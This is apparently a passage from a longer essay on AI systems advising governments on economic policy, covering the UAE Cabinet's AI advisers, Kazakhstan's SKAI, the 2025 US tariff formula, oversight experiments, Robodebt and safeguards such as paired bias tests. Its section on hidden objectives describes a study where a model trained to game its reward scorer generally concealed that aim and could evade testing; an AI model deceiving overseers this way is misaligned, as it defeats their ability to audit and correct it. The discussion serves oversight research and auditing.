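In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that an AI system would join the Cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. Officially, authority stays with people.

The UAE Cabinet approved a system called the Cabinet AI Advisor in September 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialised AI advisers that work around the clock. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations. They also track whether officials carry out the Cabinet's decisions.

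The announcement doesn't name the company whose models the advisers use, or state whether all 32 run on the same model. If they do, they might share the same mistaken view of whether a tax would drive away investment, even with different instructions, and a minister could take their agreement as confirmation. A panel of 32 human experts would probably include some who disagreed.

The advisers draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources". This keeps out unreliable websites and text planted to mislead a model, but it also gives whoever approves the list a great deal of influence. If the list included a ministry's own studies of its subsidies and left out its critics' studies, all 32 advisers would start from the same one-sided evidence.

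Outsiders would find it hard to notice. The announcement lists confidentiality among the system's core principles and doesn't mention publishing the recommendations. Cabinets everywhere keep their papers secret, with some reason, since ministers may not speak frankly if they expect to be quoted in a newspaper. However, a government could publish the system's list of approved sources, its instructions and its test results without revealing Cabinet business.

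The Cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions with the support of AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The stated aims are continuity and speed. AI might only draft and circulate the paperwork, or decisions might go ahead between meetings unless a minister objects, which would be a much larger delegation. The announcement includes the phrase "governed framework" but no explanation of what a minister has to approve.

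Formal human authority may also mean little if ministers have no time to use it. The same meeting approved the negotiation and signing of 70 international agreements and memoranda, as well as new policies on ecotourism, autonomous vehicles and the school curriculum. Spending five minutes on each of the 70 would take almost six hours. Ministers in every country therefore rely on summaries, and AI may well write better ones, but the busier the Cabinet is, the more omissions from those summaries will affect its decisions.

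### Kazakhstan's digital board member

Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, which holds the state's shares in many of the country's largest companies. In October 2025 it presented SKAI, an AI system that Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) calls an independent member of the board "with voting rights". SKAI analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other documents from the fund's history. The fund planned to use it at the next board meeting.

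SKAI's vote probably has no legal force. Samruk-Kazyna is a joint-stock company, and Kazakhstan's law on such companies has long allowed only human beings to serve as directors. Notices to the stock exchange put the board at eight members, which suggests that the fund doesn't count SKAI as one. A special rule for the fund could make an exception, but without one, SKAI's vote is best understood as a recommendation to the directors.

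Even a legally valid vote by SKAI would rarely change the result. If eight human directors and SKAI vote on an investment that needs five votes to pass, SKAI's vote decides the result only when the directors split four to four. Its analysis could influence decisions much more often, because the directors may read it before they decide.

SKAI's independence is also doubtful. Companies appoint independent directors so that the board includes people with no ties to the firm or its managers. SKAI runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a telecoms company in the fund's portfolio, and the fund supplies SKAI's documents. If the board had to decide whether to put more money into Kazakhtelecom's computing business, a human director with such close ties to the company would probably have to declare an interest.

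Nothing suggests that SKAI favours Kazakhtelecom. A test using pairs of investment proposals, identical except that Kazakhtelecom's name is changed in one, could check for this obvious risk of bias. One advantage of the arrangement is that the fund doesn't have to send confidential papers to a foreign company, because the system runs in a closed network inside the country and uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM. That reduces the influence of foreign AI companies but leaves more with the fund.

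The record of past decisions shows SKAI what the board approved, which may differ from what turned out well. Suppose the board approved nine of ten proposals from one state company, and six of the nine lost money. A system would support the company's next proposal if it had learned from the approvals, but oppose it if it had learned from the profits. SKAI could usefully remind directors of such a record, but only if someone has matched each decision with its outcome.

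### What officials do on their own

Elsewhere, officials have mostly adopted AI without giving it a formal title. The World Bank surveyed governments in 60 economies for *How are governments using AI?* and found that most use AI in some form. But 44% of their internal use is by individual public servants for small tasks, such as summarising a document or looking something up. Even in richer economies, about a third of governments say their internal use is still of this kind.

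The bank warns that "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that an employer hasn't approved, is a growing risk because access to AI is spreading faster than official guidance. In low-income economies, 58% of governments named a lack of AI policies as a barrier. Unapproved use is hard to measure, especially in a survey of governments like this one, because a finance ministry can't report what its staff do on their own phones.

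The danger for economic policy is that nobody knows a model was involved. Suppose an official has an afternoon to write a note on cutting fuel subsidies and asks a chatbot to summarise the evidence. The summary might favour one side or leave out a relevant study. The official shortens it, a manager edits it, and the minister reads two pages that look like the ministry's own work. If the ministry had approved the tool, it could at least have tested the tool for bias and recorded the official's question.

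In another survey, of 3,335 public servants in ten countries (iAfrica, 2026), more than 70% said they used AI (Center for Data Innovation, *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI*, 2026). They were more sceptical about how well their governments were deploying it. The figure is plausible, but Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the research. The survey is used in an index that ranks countries partly on how enthusiastic their public servants are about AI. A country would therefore score lower if its officials were cautious, even if they had good reasons, and this suits a company that wants governments to buy more AI.

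Some of the more routine uses are easier to judge than Diella or SKAI. The Philippines, for example, uses AI to identify taxpayers who may be declaring too little income. Auditors can check the people it picks and count how many owed more tax. The Czech central bank tested its growth forecasts in a similar way. People can check a recommendation to the Emirati Cabinet this way only if they know what it was.

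A tax office can still introduce bias through its records. Suppose it has audited 1,000 shopkeepers and caught 200 cheating (20%), but has audited only 50 doctors and caught 15 (30%). The audited doctors cheated at a higher rate, but a poorly designed AI system might learn that most tax cheats are shopkeepers, because they make up 200 of the 215 cases. If the office then sent its auditors mainly to shops, the next set of records would be even more lopsided. The office could avoid this by auditing some taxpayers at random every year.

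Disclosure would also help. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) opens by naming the models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google that its team used to label data. It says the team used other tools to shorten and clarify drafts, and that people made all the analytical judgements. Readers can't tell how any one label affected the findings, but they know which companies' models were used, and for what. Governments rarely disclose this systematically. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* finds that most countries have committed to being open about their algorithms, but few have formal standards or public registers of them.

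### The American tariff formula

The tariffs that President Donald Trump announced on 2 April 2025 are the most consequential case, though they may not have involved AI. They were new taxes on imports from most of the world, and the White House called them reciprocal. Its chart listed a rate that each country supposedly charged the United States through tariffs and other barriers. Journalists and economists soon noticed that the listed rates matched the American trade deficit with each country divided by American imports from it.

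The Office of the US Trade Representative then published its method, which looked more complicated:

tariff = (imports − exports) / (ε × φ × imports)

- ε (epsilon) is how strongly imports respond to their price. The office used 4, meaning that a 1% rise in price cuts imports by 4%.
- φ (phi) is how much of a tariff shows up in the price of imports. The office used 0.25, meaning that a 10% tariff raises the price by 2.5%.

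The formula gives the tariff that would eliminate the trade deficit with a country if nothing else changed. Multiplying the tariff by φ gives the percentage rise in price, and multiplying that by ε gives the percentage fall in imports. The formula sets this fall equal to the deficit as a share of imports. Since φ is 0.25 and ε is 4, their product is 1, and the tariff is just the deficit divided by imports.

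In 2024 the United States imported about $28.1 billion of goods from Indonesia and exported $10.2 billion to it, a deficit of $17.9 billion. Dividing 17.9 by 28.1 gives 64%, which the chart listed as the rate Indonesia charged. The administration halved this and set the tariff at 32%. Countries for which the formula gave less than 10%, including those that bought more from the United States than they sold to it, got the minimum tariff of 10%.

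Economists quickly challenged the value of φ. Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the office had used an estimate for prices in shops when the formula needed one for prices at the border. The research the office cited put the border estimate at about 0.95. With this value, Indonesia's rate would be 17%, or about 8% after halving, so the 10% minimum would apply instead of 32%.

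The choice of goal mattered at least as much as the error. The formula is designed to eliminate the US trade deficit in goods with each country, and it leaves out services, such as software and tourism, which the United States sells more of than it buys. Because the formula also doesn't include the tariffs that other countries charge, Indonesia could have abolished all of its tariffs and still faced a 32% rate if the trade in goods had stayed the same.

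Suspicion that officials had used AI began within hours of the announcement. People asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for an easy way to calculate tariffs that would even out trade deficits, and the chatbots suggested much the same formula. Some critics concluded that an official had also asked a chatbot.

The similarity is weak evidence. One widely shared prompt named the trade deficit as the problem and asked for a minimum of 10%, which gave the models much of the answer. Dividing the deficit by imports is also about the simplest way to turn a deficit into a percentage, so a person in a hurry could easily have thought of it. A chatbot with web access might also have found posts explaining the formula that evening. A more informative test would have asked models without web access to design a reciprocal tariff, without mentioning deficits. If they had often proposed this formula, the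 suspicion would have been more reasonable, though still unproven.

The office's published explanation doesn't mention AI. It shows the formula and the numbers used in it, but not who first suggested the formula or whether that person had consulted a chatbot. Only internal records, such as drafts or saved prompts, could settle the question.

Trump suspended most of the country-specific tariff rates on 9 April, hours after they took effect, and in July he announced a 19% rate for Indonesia after negotiations. Economists were able to dispute the 0.25 within days because the office had published its formula. They could not have done so if the number had appeared in a confidential recommendation to a cabinet.

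## Who answers for an AI-shaped policy, and how can hidden interests be checked?

If the American tariff formula had come from a model, the officials involved could have blamed the software. A government that uses AI needs a person who answers for the policy and a way to find out whether the advice behind it favoured someone. Existing law does more to make a person answerable than to detect slanted advice. Most rules on AI advice rely on a person to catch its mistakes, but in experiments people often miss them.

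### Setting the goal and choosing the instrument

In 1994 the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished two kinds of central bank independence. A bank with goal independence chooses its own aims, while a bank with instrument independence chooses only how to reach an aim that politicians have set. The Bank of England has instrument independence. The Chancellor sets the inflation target of 2%, and the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee sets the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter to the Chancellor.

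Ministers would choose the objective, and the AI would search for the policy that best achieves it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human in this role as "over the loop", setting objectives and reviewing overall performance instead of approving each decision. A Treasury would be using AI this way if it asked a planner for the best top tax rate under several values of g.

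However, a goal usually leaves some choices open. Suppose inflation is 5%, and a central bank could bring it down to 2% either in one year, with unemployment two points higher, or in three years, with unemployment half a point higher. Both options meet a 2% target. Central bankers choose between them and defend their choice in public. When an AI system chooses, it weighs inflation against unemployment using weights that its programmers set or that it learned in training, and ministers may not realise there was a choice.

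The division also suits interest rates better than taxes. A finance ministry that needs £8 billion could add a penny to the basic rate of income tax, raise VAT or cut pensions, and each option takes the money from different people. Choosing the instrument therefore means choosing who pays, and politicians are supposed to make that choice.

A central bank governor and a language model differ most in how they can be held to account after a mistake. A parliamentary committee can question a governor, who has to give reasons and can lose the job, although most central bank laws allow dismissal only for incapacity or serious misconduct. A language model can be questioned indefinitely, but its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the advice. In the AI bubble test, models' answers rarely acknowledged that a conflict of interest had changed their estimates. The threat of dismissal also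 has no effect on a model, which has no career to lose. It can influence the company that would lose the contract, but it gives that company a reason to please the ministry, which may not serve the public.

So a person has to hold the post. *Data Governance* also describes a condition called tracing, which requires that someone understood the system and could influence what it did. A governor who adopted a model's interest rate without understanding the model would fail this condition, even if they wrote a good letter to the Chancellor.

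### Democratic authority

Some critics would object even to an accurate, unbiased system. The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. A doctor may know what you should eat and still have no right to order you to eat it. On this view, an AI system that found the best possible tax schedule would have no more right to impose it than a clever economist would. In Britain, the Bill of Rights has forbidden the Crown to raise taxes without Parliament's consent since 1689.

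Supporters of delegation can reply that parliaments already delegate decisions to unelected people. The nine members of Britain's Monetary Policy Committee, for example, set interest rates although voters didn't choose them. If Parliament can give them that job, it could presumably give it to an AI system that does it better.

This reply is good but has limits. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposes conditions for such delegation. Among other things, the legislature should be able to state the goal clearly and check whether the agency has met it, and the agency shouldn't make major choices about who gains and who loses. Setting interest rates roughly meets these conditions, but designing a tax system doesn't, whether a committee or a machine does it.

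Replacing the committee would also remove people who live under the policies they choose and who can resign in protest or refuse an unlawful instruction. A language model can refuse instructions too, but its maker will largely have decided which ones it refuses.

For now, governments can avoid most of this argument by having a minister or a board formally adopt whatever the AI recommends, as the directors of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund presumably do with SKAI's advice. The minister or board is then responsible on paper, but whether they examine the advice or just sign it depends on how people treat advice from a machine.

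### Do people correct a machine's advice?

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofits who help Americans apply for food stamps. They took a test of 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared these suggestions in advance so that they could set the chatbot's accuracy, from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots got 76% right, 27 points more than the control group.

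Wrong suggestions did a lot of damage. The table covers the 35 questions that came with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers.

| Questions | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On easy questions, a correct suggestion added 10 points and a wrong one took away 45, so a chatbot would have to be right about 81% of the time before it helped. On hard questions, it would need to be right only 17% of the time. The 81% is a rough figure because only four questions counted as easy, but the pattern makes sense because advice can hurt people who already know the answer much more than it can help them.

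The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought it was and its actual accuracy was 0.04, which is close to zero. They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and the chatbot's quality made no clear difference to how often they agreed with it.

The caseworkers spent well under a minute on a typical question and couldn't look anything up, and 37% of them failed an attention check. A Treasury economist working on a budget has more time, and has colleagues who will read the draft. But the caseworkers' questions had right answers that an expert could verify, which forecasts often don't.

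People can also give advice too little weight or scrutinise it in the wrong way. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system had no information on gender or nationality, and the "generic" one used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

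Participants followed both systems equally, but not very closely. Even when the grades were far apart, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time. This was still enough to change the outcome. People deciding alone tended to favour women, but that preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one.

Participants followed the system just as readily after being warned that it might discriminate, so telling officials that a model's maker has a stake in a tax may not make them more careful either. In follow-up interviews, participants also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. An official who suspects that a model is biased might likewise say nothing if the minister likes its answer.

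*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, reviews many earlier studies and argues that requiring human oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable without making it safer. Police officers have followed incorrect advice from algorithms they had no duty to obey. American judges often depart from algorithmic advice, but usually in ways that make their decisions worse.

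Officials can sometimes catch a model's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who screened calls about child welfare with the help of a computer's risk score. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and the staff, who also had the call itself and other information about each family, were less likely to follow those scores. The paper also cites evidence that people rely too much on a machine when the task is complex and time is short, and less when they expect to answer for the decision. A minister with ten minutes and a two-page summary would be much less able to object than these staff were. To make use of these findings, a finance ministry could have officials write down their own estimate before they see the model's.

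*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that decision-makers may also try to reduce their own responsibility by following a computer's advice.

### Robodebt

Australia has had a scandal over who was responsible for an automated policy. From 2015 its government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments from people on benefits. Robodebt used a fixed rule rather than one learned from data, and IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who points out that it was "not technically an AI system".

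The rule took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in all, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The student receives a demand for repayment despite having reported everything correctly.

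The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to settle for A$1.2 billion the following year.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, then spent almost a year working out who was to blame. Ministers had wanted savings, and officials had wanted to oblige them. No one had acted on lawyers' doubts, and a computer had produced the debts, so everyone involved could blame someone else. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, in a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

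The method was easy to understand, and anyone with the student's payslips could show that it gave the wrong answer. The scheme lasted almost five years because people who knew about the problem didn't stop it. A machine-learning system could make the same failure harder to discover. Its errors might affect some people and not others for no visible reason, and officials could more plausibly say they hadn't known.

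According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, Holmes recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to get them reviewed, and that departments open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. The government accepted 56 recommendations fully or in principle and said it would consider a statutory body to audit automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It rejected a separate proposal to end the blanket exemption of cabinet papers from freedom of information law. Those papers would probably include AI advice on a budget.

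### What the law requires

Most law on automated decisions protects individuals. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU's highest court interpreted this broadly in 2023, when it held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a bank relies heavily on it. But changing the basic rate of income tax is not a decision about any one person, so Article 22 doesn't apply.

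The EU AI Act has a similar gap. Its strictest duties, which the EU is still phasing in, apply to a list of high-risk uses that includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits and assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires that people overseeing these systems can understand their limits, watch for relying on them too much, and override them. The list doesn't include setting interest rates or writing budgets, so the strict duties don't cover a system that advises a minister to cut housing benefit for everyone, though they do cover one that decides whether a single family gets it.

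Whatever a general-purpose model is used for, the company that makes it has duties under the Act, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The makers of the most capable models also have to assess serious risks. None of these duties specifically requires a company to test whether its model favours the company.

Australia could go further. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5* gives a Senate committee's definition of automated decision-making, which includes systems that recommend a decision to a person or guide them through the facts. This definition would remove the excuse that a human made the final choice, but it applies to administrative decisions and probably wouldn't cover a budget.

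Duties to give reasons cover more of economic policy. The EU's treaties require its legal acts to state their reasons. American law requires the Federal Reserve to record how members voted on monetary policy and why. But Britain's Parliament doesn't have to give reasons for a tax it passes. None of these duties would necessarily reveal that a model had influenced the decision. A minister who followed a model's advice could satisfy such a duty with arguments that a model wrote afterwards.

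The most relevant official guidance is *Artificial Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policymaking* (Videgaray, Aghion and colleagues, 2024), a panel's report to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of rich democracies. Its ten recommendations are not binding. The panel advised governments to build their own AI expertise quickly, adopt a strategy for buying AI and be open about trade-offs, such as that between a system's accuracy and how well anyone can explain it. It wanted AI in tax collection to complement human judgement, and warned that opaque systems could conflict with a right to an explanation.

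The recommendation on buying AI covers fairness, transparency, cost, and energy and water use, but not the supplier's own stake in economic policy. The panel's advice on expertise may help more, because a ministry without skilled staff depends on contractors even to decide what to buy, and it couldn't design a test that might embarrass them.

### A test that a finance ministry could run

A paired test needs only ordinary access to the model. Suppose a ministry uses a model to screen subsidy applications for new data centres. The ministry writes one realistic application and makes two copies that differ only in the applicant's name. One names company A, which made the model, and the other names its competitor, company B. The ministry submits each copy 200 times, each time in a new conversation. In this invented example, the model approves company A's application 124 times (62%) and company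 B's 100 times (50%).

The gap is 12 percentage points, but some of it could be luck. The usual 95% margin of error for a gap between two percentages is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. With approval rates of 0.62 and 0.50 and 200 runs each, the margin is 9.7 points. The true gap is therefore probably between about 2 and 22 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With only 50 runs each, the margin would have been 19 points, and chance alone could have explained the same 12-point gap.

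The ministry still couldn't conclude that the model favours its maker. Company A might have a better record of finishing its data centres, in which case any sensible model would prefer it. To check, the ministry can give the same two applications to a model from a third company with no stake in either. These figures are also invented:

| | Approves company A | Approves company B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
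| Company A's model | 62% | 50% | 12 points (± 9.7) |
| Third company's model | 56% | 52% | 4 points (± 9.8) |

Company A's model favours its maker by 8 points more than the other model does, but the margin of error is 13.7 points because it combines the uncertainty of both tests, so the result is no longer clear. Running each version 800 times would cut the margin to 6.9 points, and a difference that stayed at 8 points would then give the ministry good evidence of favouritism. Across 100 real applications for £5 million each, a bias of that size would add about £40 million in approvals.

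The ministry should also use several wordings and several kinds of application, since 800 runs of one text show only how the model treats that text. It should decide in advance which comparisons count, because 20 independent tests of an unbiased model have a 64% chance of producing at least one result that looks biased at the usual 95% standard. It should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

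Calling the model would probably cost much less than paying staff to write convincing applications. But the test would miss a preference for the whole AI industry, and would almost certainly miss a bias that appeared only in response to an unusual trigger. It could also fail if the model recognised that it was being tested.

### Searching for a planted objective

Anthropic tried a more thorough kind of search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a secret objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it.

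The objective was to give whatever answers the scoring system used in training would rate most highly, even if users wouldn't want them. The researchers first trained the model on made-up documents describing supposed flaws in such scoring systems, such as giving recipes higher marks for including chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than just a list of tricks. When asked directly, it generally didn't admit to the aim.

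The teams knew that something was wrong with the model, but not what. Three of them could examine its internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included questioning the model in unusual ways, tracing which internal features were active when it answered, and searching the data for related documents. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find the objective.

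A ministry that rents a model from an AI company is usually in the fourth team's position. It can run paired tests, but it can't search the training data for documents that taught the model a preference. One team's failure is weak evidence that outside questioning can't work, since a larger team with more time might have succeeded. The exercise was also easier than a real audit in some ways, because the teams knew there was something to find and the training data contained documents that practically described it. A real preference for low taxes on computing might come from millions of ordinary sentences, with no single document describing it.

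Governments could ask for the access that the three successful teams had. Companies would object that the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the training data are trade secrets. One compromise would be to let vetted auditors work on company premises, as bank supervisors do.

### What other safeguards cover and cost

No single safeguard deals well with all four places where hidden interests can enter: the objective, the training, the maker and the operator.

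| Safeguard | Entry points it covers | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Paired tests | Training, maker | Staff time, repeated after every update |
| Search of the model and its training data | Training, maker | Specialist auditors, and access that companies rarely give |
| Published objectives and prompts | Objective, operator | Less confidentiality, and firms can exploit a known formula |
| Conflict-of-interest rules for suppliers | Maker | Fewer bidders, and perhaps a weaker model |
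| Several competing models | Training, maker | More contracts, and disagreements that someone has to settle |
| State-run model | Maker | A large investment, and more power for the operator |
| Outside review | All four, if reviewers have full access | Delay, skilled staff and a risk of leaks |

Publishing is the easiest of these. A ministry could release the objective it gave a planner, or the instructions it gave a language model, as the American trade office released its tariff formula. xAI has published Grok's instructions since May 2025, so commercial secrecy isn't always an obstacle. Publication would expose a ministry that told its model to play down the costs of a favoured policy. But it can't reveal a bias from training, which doesn't appear in the instructions. Someone also has to check that the published instructions are the ones in use.

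Rules for AI suppliers could borrow from those in auditing and government procurement. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States banned accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies whose books they audit. American procurement rules have long restricted when a firm that writes the specification for a purchase can also supply it. A finance ministry could refuse to use a company's model on any measure that would affect that company more than others, and require suppliers to declare what they are lobbying for.

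This would work for a fine or a merger involving one company, but not for a tax on computing power, which every leading AI company would have to pay. If the ministry ran a downloadable model on its own computers, its questions would stay private and the maker couldn't change the model, but any preference the model learned in training would remain.

Depending on one supplier weakens every other safeguard. If a ministry has built its forecasts, drafting tools and staff training around one company's model, it will find it hard to leave even after a bad test result, and the company will know that. Contracts can limit the damage by guaranteeing that a tested version stays available for a fixed period, requiring notice before updates, and giving the ministry the right to publish its test results and take its records to another supplier. These terms are easiest to get before the ministry signs,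 while several companies are still competing.

Using several models can dilute one company's influence, but it protects less against biases the models share. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts for a city government, saw recommendations from two AI systems and then revised their forecasts. They gave their own first judgement about a third of the weight. Suppose they split the rest equally between the two systems when forecasting revenue from a levy that will raise £200 million. If one system's estimate is £60 million too low and the other two estimates are correct, the final forecast will be £20 million too low. If both systems share the bias, as models trained on similar text may well do, it will be £40 million too low. Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement because it shows officials which assumption to check.

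A state-run model would remove the maker's commercial interest. Switzerland's public universities released one, Apertus, in 2025 along with its training data, so anyone can search that data as Anthropic's three successful teams did. Such models have so far been less capable than the best commercial ones, and keeping up would be expensive. A model the government controlled in secret would also be a poor defence against the government's own interests. Publishing the data and instructions, and leaving control with a university or another independent body, would partly solve that problem.

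Outside review can cover the most, but only if the reviewers can see the system. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists disputes over government algorithms and records how much access there was to each system. Challenges succeeded with full access in Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and a case about medical benefits in Idaho, while a challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system failed with no access. Access may not explain the difference, since a scandal already in the news is more likely to get an inquiry with the power to demand documents.

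All of those inquiries came after people had lost money. For taxes and budgets, a fiscal council could investigate earlier. When Britain's OBR checks the Treasury's costings before a Budget, it could also ask which models the Treasury had used, read the prompts and the rejected answers, and run its own paired tests. This would need more staff and add time to an already rushed process. The OBR would also have to avoid relying on the same model as the Treasury, because it might repeat the Treasury's mistakes and so fail to notice them.
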